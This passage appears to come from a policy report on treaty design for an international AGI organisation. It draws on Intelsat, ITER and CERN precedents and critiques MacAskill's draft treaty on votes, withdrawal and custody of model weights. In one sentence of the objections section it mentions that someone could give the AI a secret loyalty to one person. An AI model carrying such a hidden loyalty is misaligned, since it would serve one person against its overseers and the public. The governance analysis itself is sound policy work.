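Neither route makes American membership secure. AIP (2006) reports that the United States left ITER's design phase in 1998 over costs and management, then announced in 2003 that it would return. Presidents have also withdrawn the country from treaties that the Senate approved. Nevitt and Patel (2026), in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*, write that the Supreme Court declined in 1979 to decide whether President Carter could end a defence treaty with Taiwan on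 his own. Most legal scholars now accept that presidents have this power if they follow the treaty's own exit rules. The legal scholar Harold Koh disagrees, arguing that leaving should require the same kind of approval as joining, but no court has adopted this rule.

Congress could try to restrict withdrawal in the statute that authorises membership. In 2019, it required four months' notice before withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty on surveillance flights, but the Justice Department said the requirement interfered with the president's exclusive powers. Partners in an AI body should therefore not rely on such a restriction.

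A statute can still give American courts rules to enforce while the United States remains a member. Rein and Frank describe a 1988 case in which a federal appeals court set aside a licence for satellite service between the United States and Jamaica. The regulator had approved the service only because it was cheaper than Intelsat's, and the court held that the statute protected Intelsat from competition based on price alone.

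### Intelsat's interim agreement as a bargain

President Kennedy signed the satellite act on 31 August 1962, and COMSAT was created on 1 February 1963, according to its own history (COMSAT 1978). Governments could sign the interim agreement less than two years after the act because they left the permanent terms for later.

Forethought reports that the United States committed to an international system before it had a serious plan for how that would work. American officials wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries. They also feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a private monopoly that served only rich countries. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology.

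The Americans got a majority of the votes, the role of manager for COMSAT, and what Rein and Frank describe as essentially a promise from every member not to authorise competing satellites. The allies got satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to the inventions and technical data. They could also own the ground stations in their own countries, and the supermajority rules gave them some influence over the largest decisions.

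They also got a promise to renegotiate. Under Article IX of the UK Foreign Office text, Intelsat's committee had to report on permanent terms by 1 January 1969, and the report had to represent "all shades of opinion". The United States then had three months to call a conference. The new terms had to protect existing investments, stay open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union and give all parties a chance to influence general policy. The target for bringing them into force was 1 January 1970.

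The process took three years longer than that. The committee reported in December 1968, and the first conference met the following February. A second conference, in early 1970, made progress only after Japan and Australia proposed a compromise. A working group spent the rest of the year drafting, and a final conference agreed on the text in May 1971. The United States accepted the weaker position it had expected.

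The United States could have stalled the talks, because the interim agreement had no end date and the country would have kept its favourable terms until they succeeded. But foreign governments controlled the ground stations and telephone networks needed at the other end of every international call. The United States also wanted to use the system to show that it treated its partners well, and breaking a promise would have undermined that.

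A country with a lasting lead in AI would have less reason to keep such a promise. It could run a model at home and sell answers abroad over the internet. Its partners would still have leverage if it needed their chips, chipmaking machines or electricity, but that leverage could shrink as the country built its own supply. Its lead might also grow during the interim period, partly because of its partners' money.

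Drafters can make a promise to negotiate a permanent treaty more credible by writing the fallback terms in advance. For example, if the members have not agreed on a permanent treaty after three years, the largest member's votes could automatically fall to 40 per cent and management could pass to an international director. The other members' supply commitments could expire on the same day. A simple expiry date would be worse, because if the treaty ended, the country with the data centres would probably keep the model. Automatic terms still depend on the largest member obeying them, so they work best if the other members still control something it cannot quickly replace.

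### Changing the treaty

Any change to ITER's treaty needs a unanimous recommendation from the council and then ratification by all seven parties. This rule protects each party, but it could become a problem even without a political dispute. The 35-year treaty expires in October 2042 and reserves its last five years for shutting the plant down, unless France agrees to a shorter period. Without that agreement, shutdown would begin in 2037, two years before ITER now plans to use its full fusion fuel.

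The council can extend the treaty by up to ten years in total, but it must agree unanimously at least six years before the treaty expires, so by October 2036. A single member could block the extension and leave the others with a reactor that had hardly begun its main experiments.

Intelsat's 1971 agreement was easier to change. After the Assembly of Parties approved an amendment, two-thirds of the member states could bring it into force by ratifying it, provided they held two-thirds of the investment shares. So could 85 per cent of the states, whatever shares they held. The amendment then bound every member, including those that had voted against it. A large investor could block the first route on its own, but not the second.

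An AI body will need to change some rules within weeks, such as the list of dangerous capabilities to test for. The treaty could put these rules in technical annexes that the council can amend by majority vote. Changes to the purpose, the liability shares or the custody of model weights should need ratification, because parliaments approved the treaty because of those terms. If an amendment can bind a member against its will, the treaty should also let that member leave without the usual waiting period, but the member should still have to meet its other exit duties.

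### Suspension and disputes

An Intelsat investor whose payment was three months overdue automatically lost its rights but kept all its obligations. If it had still not paid after another three months, the other investors could decide that it had withdrawn. The Assembly could decide the same about a government that broke the treaty. An AI body would face more urgent breaches than late payment, such as a member blocking inspectors or copying weights. In those cases the director should be able to suspend the member's access to the model the same day, and the council could review the decision within a fortnight.

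ITER's treaty has no clause on suspending or expelling a member. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, CERN could end its cooperation with Russia by not renewing an agreement, because Russia had never been a member state. The agreement expired on 30 November 2024, and hundreds of scientists at Russian institutes lost access to the laboratory.

Russia stayed in ITER, where it is a full party, after it invaded Ukraine. The ITER agreement has no expulsion clause, and the other members could not add one without Russia's consent. General treaty law lets the other parties act together against a member that seriously breaches the treaty, but the invasion did not breach the ITER agreement. The project also needed Russian components, including a large magnet coil that left St Petersburg in late 2022. An AI treaty should state whether a member can be suspended for conduct outside the project, such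 as attacking another member. A body that includes rival powers may have to do without a clause allowing this, since each rival would expect the others to use it.

Under Intelsat's compulsory arbitration, a case already under way continued after a state left, but a new dispute could go to arbitration only if the former member agreed. This gap would matter much more for AI, because disputes over copied weights are likely to begin after a member has left. An AI treaty should therefore keep former members bound to arbitration for perhaps ten years after they leave. ITER's softer procedure, in which the chair of the council mediates within set time limits, would suit disputes about schedules or staff but not a case of suspected theft.

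### Withdrawal

Intelsat let any member leave on three months' notice. The member lost its votes as soon as the notice arrived, and its investor still had to pay its share of earlier commitments and liabilities. Under the 1971 agreement, no member had to leave because its status in the International Telecommunication Union had changed, so the government in Taiwan could stay after losing its seat there. It gave notice in September 1976 and had left by 10 December, eight months before the People's Republic joined.

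ITER makes leaving much harder. Euratom, as host, can never withdraw, and the other six members could not do so during the first ten years, which ended in October 2017. A member that gave notice in December 2026 would leave at the end of the following financial year. It would still owe its full contribution to construction, and if it left while the plant was operating, it would also owe its share of the cost of dismantling the plant. These terms protect the other members' money, but only if the departing government pays for a project it no longer wants.

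The United States tested the general rules on withdrawal in January 2026. The presidential memorandum *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Federal Register, 2026) directed American agencies to withdraw from 66 bodies, 31 of them connected with the United Nations. The list includes the International Renewable Energy Agency and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but not ITER. The review of other organisations is continuing, according to the memorandum.

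The memorandum did not itself end membership of all 66 bodies. For the UN bodies, it defined withdrawal as ending participation or funding "to the extent permitted by law". Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal* (2026) pointed out that this was not quite a formal decision to leave the UN climate convention. According to the United Nations (2026), the United States gave formal notice on 27 February, and its withdrawal takes effect a year later. Some of the other bodies have no treaty to leave. The Global Counterterrorism Forum, for example, is based only on a joint statement by ministers (Jain, *Sixty-Six at Once*, 2026).

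Jain adds that a state remains bound by obligations it incurred before leaving, but that other states have few ways to enforce them against a powerful state. Drawing on work by the legal scholar Laurence Helfer, Jain suggests building penalties for leaving into treaties, such as fines or a phased loss of privileges. For an AI body, the most useful penalties are those that take effect without a court order, such as cutting off a member's access to the model, because the body may never collect a fine.

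A long ban on leaving would be risky for an AI body. ITER's members could accept ten years because they knew roughly what they were building. An AI body might produce something in its second year that a member considers dangerous, and a government that cannot lawfully leave might do so anyway and feel free to ignore its remaining duties. A one-year notice period, with obligations that continue after departure, would be easier to respect. Host states need a longer notice period so that the organisation has time to move or erase every copy of the weights on their territory.

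### When a member leaves with the model

A member that leaves an AI body can return every chip and still keep a copy of the model, and its engineers will remember how they trained it. Under ITER's treaty, withdrawal does not affect continuing obligations, which would probably include the duty to use shared technology only for peaceful purposes. That rule and Urenco's lasting secrecy duties are useful starting points, but neither was designed for a product that fits on a few disks.

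An AI treaty could combine several clauses.

- The organisation ends the member's special access when it receives notice of withdrawal, as Intelsat did with votes. Ordinary customers, such as hospitals, could keep using the model for a transition period. A government that plans its exit will do its copying before it gives notice.
- The member returns or destroys every copy, and a senior official certifies this in writing. Inspectors may search its data centres for two years afterwards. They might find a running copy, which needs many chips, but they would probably miss an encrypted one in a safe.
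- The organisation encrypts its stored weights with a new key and destroys the old versions. Otherwise the departing member's part of the old key would still help to open an old backup. This does nothing about weights the member has already decrypted.
- Duties on secrecy, military use and transfer to others continue after exit, and they cover modified models and models trained on the original's outputs. It is hard to prove where a model came from once someone has retrained it heavily.
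- The organisation pays out the member's financial interest over several years and stops if inspectors find a breach. For a government that believes the model will decide a war or transform its economy, the money will not matter much.
- Engineers promise not to disclose secrets or work on a rival frontier model for a year after they leave. The organisation can enforce this against some individuals, but a government is unlikely to enforce it against engineers it has just called home.
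- The remaining members stop supplying advanced chips to a state that keeps the weights. This could be the strongest clause against a small member. It would be weak if the departing member were the United States, whose companies design most of those chips.

If a departing member steals a copy of a model, that copy will soon fall behind as long as the body keeps improving its own models. But the member can also improve its copy, and an old model can still do serious harm. This is a further reason not to give members copies.

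### Dissolution and privatisation

Members may also decide that they no longer need a treaty body. Katkin's *Communication Breakdown* describes Intelsat's original task as guaranteeing international telecommunications to every nation. By the 1990s, fibre-optic cables and private satellites were taking its business. Competition in rich countries forced it to cut prices, and because it had to charge everyone the same rates, poor countries benefited too. Forethought adds that the United States had less reason to support this arrangement once the Cold War was over. The Senate Commerce Committee (1999) recommended a bill to promote privatisation, and Congress passed a law in 2000.

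In July 2001 Intelsat transferred its satellites and business to a new company, and the former investors received shares in it. A small treaty organisation, ITSO, remained to supervise the company's public duties. The company had to keep its worldwide coverage, offer service without discrimination and honour a "lifeline connectivity obligation", the amended treaty's term for special contracts for customers in countries that depended heavily on Intelsat (Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs, 2009). The amended treaty also linked the company's use of its inherited radio frequencies to these duties.

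The company later changed hands several times and went through bankruptcy between 2020 and 2022. SES, a satellite operator from Luxembourg, bought it in July 2025 for $3.1 billion. ITSO was still supervising the company's public duties at the time. ITSO has many member states but no satellites, so its influence depends mainly on its agreements with the company and on the governments that license the frequencies.

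An AI body could follow the same path if private models overtook its own or if its members no longer wanted to fund it. Selling the weights would be unwise, because a later owner might move them to a country that had not accepted the treaty. The remaining organisation could instead keep ownership and license the model to the company. It would need enough money and technical staff to check how the company used the model, and the right to end the licence if the company breached its obligations or found a buyer the members had not approved.

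If no company takes over, the members must delete the weights, hand them to another international organisation or share them out. Sharing them would give every member the unrestricted copy that the treaty had denied it. The treaty should name a default in case the members cannot agree. If the default were deletion, any member could destroy the model by prolonging the talks. The default could instead be to keep a sealed backup, with its key still divided among the former members and a small fund to pay for guarding it.

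## Testing a draft: MacAskill's treaty for an AGI organisation

William MacAskill's draft treaty for an AGI organisation, which the research group Forethought published in January 2026, has no rules on withdrawal and lacks several other clauses that a government lawyer would look for first. MacAskill presents it as work in progress, from research he does not plan to continue, and calls it "almost certainly off-base in the specifics". He wrote it in plain English so that readers could picture such a body and criticise it. The treaty is an appendix to a longer proposal and omits some of that proposal's main safeguards.

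### The terms

The organisation, provisionally called "Intelsat for AGI", would build AGI that is safe, secure and beneficial. Its nine founders would be the five members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join later. Both could join as ordinary members.

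Members promise not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP unless the organisation approves. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. A hundred thousand chips, each continuously doing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would reach the threshold in about 116 days. To get approval, a member must accept checks that its model will not be able to automate much of AI research. The organisation can change the threshold.

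One or more companies would develop the models under contract, and the organisation would own the results. MacAskill wants the organisation to pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. That should give it enough of a lead to slow down at dangerous moments. He accepts that this would also bring AGI sooner.

The United States gets 52 per cent of the equity and the other founders get 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent goes to countries "in good standing", meaning those that have not trained models above the threshold without permission or attacked members. Half of that 10 per cent is divided equally among these countries and half in proportion to population. The remaining 23 per cent is for sale in stages to other members, including companies, which share the profits but have no votes. Countries that are not in good standing lose all AI-related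 trade.

These terms are interim, with definitive arrangements due within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains why. If AI improved very quickly after AGI, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, and people would design a better one later with AI's help. The note also favours fixed votes over votes allocated by population, because a country might otherwise gain control by creating huge numbers of digital citizens.

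### Counting the votes

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can take them alone. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), the plan deliberately gives other countries real influence over only a few decisions, to make it easier for the United States to accept. The other members' protection therefore depends on the two-thirds rule for "major decisions", which include choosing the developer, limiting what values the model may have, deploying the model, releasing its weights and amending the treaty.

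The draft does not define the total used to calculate the two-thirds majority needed to amend the treaty. If companies buy the whole 23 per cent and the organisation counts only voting shares, the United States has 52 out of 77, or 67.5 per cent. That is just over two-thirds, so the United States could amend the treaty alone.

This could happen without any company buying a share. Unsold shares carry no votes either, so on the same reading the United States would have 67.5 per cent of the vote when the organisation opened. That would fall below two-thirds once other countries had bought more than one percentage point of the equity.

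The free shares of countries in good standing may not carry votes either. The treaty text lists influence over decisions as a benefit members receive beyond what those countries get. If those shares carry no votes, the American share of the votes is even larger.

| Shares that count | US share | Treaty text: can the US pass a major decision alone? | Main proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 points, because countries buy the whole 23 per cent or the total includes company shares | 52.0% | No, it is 14.7 points short | Also needs five other founders |
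| 77 points, because companies hold the 23 per cent or nobody has bought it | 67.5% | Yes | Needs five other founders |
| 90 points, because countries buy the 23 per cent but free shares carry no votes | 57.8% | No, it is 8 points short | Also needs five other founders |
| 67 points, because neither the 23 per cent nor the free shares carry votes | 77.6% | Yes | Needs five other founders |

The last column differs because MacAskill's main proposal also requires two-thirds of the founders, or six of nine, to agree to a major decision. The treaty text omits this rule, so the United States could get the remaining votes it needs from countries that bought shares later, and pass a major decision even if all eight other founders voted against it.

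Intelsat offers two possible repairs, which Forethought describes: the fixed number of extra votes required in 1964, and the later limit of 40 per cent for any one member. A limit of 40 per cent would end the American majority on ordinary decisions, which MacAskill thinks the United States would insist on. A lighter repair would keep the 52 per cent but stop it from growing. The following wording is illustrative:

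> The Member States have 100 votes in total. The United States has 52, and the other Member States divide the remaining 48 in proportion to their voting shares. A major decision requires two-thirds of all votes and the agreement of at least six Founding Members.

The United States would then always need 14.7 votes from others, whoever bought the shares. However, any four founders could block a major decision. If the eight smaller founders divided their 15 per cent in proportion to the size of their economies, the four smallest would together hold less than 4 per cent of the equity. Such a veto may be acceptable for amendments and releases of weights, but the founders should consider a time limit for choosing a contractor.

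Even under the repaired rule, the other members could not act against the United States, because enforcement is a major decision and they have at most 48 votes. A member accused of a breach should therefore have no vote on the response, as under general treaty law.

The list of major decisions omits three powers that it should include, so a simple majority would probably control them. The United States could approve an American company's training run outside the project, or raise the threshold so that the run no longer needed approval. It could also choose the experts who decide whether AGI exists, and so influence when the interim terms end.

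### The other clauses

"Present" in the table means that the treaty text has a usable rule, though it may still need work.

| Clause | In the draft | What is wrong | Precedent and change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Present | No order of priority between building AGI and building it safely | Intelsat's ranked objectives, with safety first |
| Limits on outside training | Vague | Binds "member countries" without mentioning their companies | Intelsat's wording on any person within a member's jurisdiction, plus a rule for counting later training |
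| Organs | Missing | No council, director or staff | Intelsat's assembly and board, with a seat for every founder |
| Legal personality | Missing | The body has no stated capacity to own its models | ITER's two-part clause, with weights named as property |
| Immunities | Missing | A host could search the site or seize the servers | ITER's protection of archives, extended to weights, with a tribunal for injured outsiders |
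| Contributions | Vague | Allows cash, goods or services but sets no values | ITER's credit system, using market prices on delivery |
| Ownership of models | Present | Does not say what contractors bring or keep | ITER's rules on background rights, plus a duty to delete copies |
| Custody of weights | Missing | Divided keys and shutdown switches appear only in the main proposal | Urenco's security annex, rewritten for encrypted files |
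| Liability | Missing | Nobody has to pay if the body cannot | The space liability convention, with a ceiling and direct claims by victims |
| Safety | Vague | Leaves a "responsible scaling policy" for later and names nobody who can order a halt | ITER's hold points, under an independent inspectorate |
| Export controls | Missing | A member could promise chips and then refuse a licence | The AUKUS exemption, agreed before the body orders chips |
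| Trade penalties | Vague | May conflict with members' duty to treat trading partners equally | The World Trade Organization's security exception, with a published test |
| Disputes | Missing | No court or arbitrator | Intelsat's compulsory arbitration, extended to former members |
| Amendment | Present | No ratification at home | Intelsat's double threshold of states and investment shares |
| Withdrawal | Missing | A member could leave with copies and no stated duties | Urenco's lasting secrecy duties, plus deletion and inspection |
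| Entry into force | Missing | No number or list of states that must ratify | CERN's mix of a named host, a minimum number of states and a share of contributions |
| End of the interim period | Vague | A deadline but no procedure | Intelsat's dates for a report and a conference, plus automatic fallback terms |

The treaty places half the computing power in the United States and half on the territory of "a Founding Member country or countries". The United States is a founding member, so this wording would allow all the computing power to be in the United States. Changing "a Founding Member" to "another Founding Member" would fix this.

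The main proposal provides for a board, with seats only for countries that hold more than 1 per cent of the investment. If the founders divided their shares by economic size, New Zealand would hold about 0.2 per cent, so it would have no seat despite being a founder.

The proposal would give leaders of every founding country access to shutdown switches, to stop the United States from seizing the project once it has AGI. MacAskill suspects that the United States would refuse, and suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy them. Bostrom describes a less drastic method for his own model. Each country regularly sends the data centres a signed message, and the machines run only while enough messages arrive. If nine founders took part and the machines needed six messages, any four could stop them by withholding their messages, which would match the voting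 rule. A host with full control of the hardware might still remove the check, and a broken network could stop the machines by accident.

The plan could also leave the organisation short of money. Founders are supposed to invest in proportion to their equity, but countries in good standing get their 10 per cent free, so the holders of the other 90 per cent have to provide all the money. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue. For a run of that size, the United States would owe about $578 billion and the other founders $167 billion between them. The remaining $256 billion would have to come from buyers who may never appear. The treaty should state whether the founders would cover a shortfall or the organisation would train a smaller model.

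The rules on good standing need a start date. As written, a country fails if it has ever tried to train a model above the threshold without permission, even if it did so before the organisation existed. A country that loses good standing cannot regain it. The text also says "members" where it plainly means non-members. It allows only members to buy advanced chips, and gives Nvidia's H100 as an example. That chip dates from 2022, so a Brazilian university could lose access to fairly old equipment even if Brazil had kept every rule.

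The drafters could borrow a definition from the 1971 Intelsat agreement so that the organisation can start work before every founder has ratified. That agreement, as printed in Tractatenblad (1972), defines a party to include a state for which it has "been provisionally applied". An AGI treaty could give such states votes on the budget.

The date for renegotiation is the hardest of these problems to fix. The treaty defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful "tasks" more cheaply than people, and does not limit these to mental work. A system that outperformed every scientist but could not repair a roof might not count, and the interim terms could last until 2045. If AGI arrived and made its owner as powerful as Forethought fears, the other members might have nothing left to bargain with five years later. The treaty should tie the talks to an earlier event, such as the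 first model that can do most of the work of AI research.

### Objections to the draft and to a monopoly

The most serious objection comes from the organisation that published the draft. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes that merging Western AGI projects would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. If the merged project had no competitors, fewer outsiders would have the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing. The project would have less reason to sell its best systems, so the rest of the world would have weaker AI. It would also work more closely with the US government, and someone could more easily give the AI a secret loyalty to one person. Designers could add checks and balances, but a powerful project could drop those more easily than a company could get rid of its competitors.

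The note calls this a best guess and warns against confidence either way. It also considers a single Western project in general, whereas MacAskill's includes nine governments. He argues that if one of them became authoritarian, the others could resist. That depends on their having the means to do so, and the treaty text leaves out the founders' vote, the shutdown switches and the divided keys.

MacAskill also considers the alternatives. A project run by the United States alone would have no foreign partners to restrain it. Private companies might race each other, and one could pull far ahead and answer to even fewer people. His main doubts are that, compared with well-regulated companies, the organisation would be unusual, could make slow or poor decisions, and could concentrate power. He has become more hesitant since he first wrote the proposal. He now thinks it more likely that AI's improvement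 of its own software will have a fairly modest effect and that ordinary commercial incentives will make AI do what people want, both of which weaken the case for a monopoly.

It is also unclear whether a monopoly would slow the race with China. According to Forethought's 2024 note, China might merge its own projects in response and try harder to steal the model. A merged project would have fewer systems to protect, but each would be a more valuable target. MacAskill hopes to reduce the danger by giving outsiders a share of the profits and a promise not to use AI against their sovereignty. The draft has no means of enforcing that promise, and Forethought's study of Intelsat did not settle whether anyone could enforce commitments against a member with a decisive lead. One reader of the proposal pointed to the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy,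 which failed after the nuclear race had begun.

Another reader called the voting scheme a permanent world dictatorship by the five English-speaking founders, saying they would hold 67 per cent of the votes. That figure also includes the votes of Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, and the treaty is meant to be temporary. The complaint is still reasonable, because nine countries would decide matters that affect everyone. MacAskill agrees that the founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most people, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to give anyone outside the United States a say.

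Forethought's note on world government goes further and argues that including every country might increase the risk of authoritarian rule. It cites a survey in 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people said rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country. In the countries most likely to join the project, 31 per cent agreed. But respondents were judging how their own countries should be governed, so the survey does not show how their diplomats would vote on an international board, where even an authoritarian state would have reason to stop another country from taking control.

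The United States would have to be persuaded too. MacAskill says the benefits for it would include shared costs, foreign talent and first claim on advanced chips. Allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or close their markets to American AI. He admits that such threats look very unlikely now, but expects governments to behave differently if they believe AGI is near and could leave them powerless. He thinks American leaders probably will not expect AI progress to speed up that dramatically, in which case sharing the cost becomes a more important reason to join.

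AI companies may also be reluctant. Bostrom points out that they could find a contract from an international body less appealing than continuing their own projects. But foreign governments might prefer a treaty body to shares in an American company, because the United States would not tax their profits from it. The draft should state this tax exemption explicitly.

Other critics want nobody to build artificial superintelligence, and If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* sets out terms for governments that share that aim. These critics argue that if nobody knows how to control a superintelligent AI, it makes no difference whether a company or an international organisation builds it. MacAskill replies that a monopoly would be free to pause while researchers worked on control. His treaty lets the organisation pause but does not require it to stop if the research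 fails, and under the main proposal the organisation is expected to build superintelligence eventually. A drafter could meet part of the objection by banning any further large training run until independent inspectors accept the evidence that the last model is under control.

### A checklist for any such treaty

1. **Text.** Does every safeguard that ministers have promised appear in the treaty itself?
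2. **Purpose.** May the body train a frontier model? What must it do when speed and safety conflict?
3. **Outside projects.** Do the limits cover companies and armed forces? Who can grant exceptions?
4. **Votes.** What is each member's share on the first day, after every sale of shares, and if companies buy all they can? Who can pass or block a decision alone?
5. **Breaches.** Does an accused member have to stay out of the vote?
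6. **Legal status.** Can the body own model weights and bring claims in every member's courts?
7. **Immunity.** Where can a customer, an employee or an injured stranger bring a claim?
8. **Money.** Who pays if a member defaults or nobody buys the shares?
9. **Weights.** Who may hold, run, change, copy, license and delete them? What does the contractor keep?
10. **Liability.** If the body owes $10 billion and has $2 billion, who pays the rest?
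11. **Safety.** Who outside the council can halt a training run, and for how long?
12. **Supplies.** Can a member's export law block chips that it has promised?
13. **Start.** Which states must ratify, and what may the body do before then?
14. **Change.** If members miss the deadline for new terms, what happens automatically?
15. **Exit.** What must a departing member return or destroy, who checks, and who settles a later dispute?
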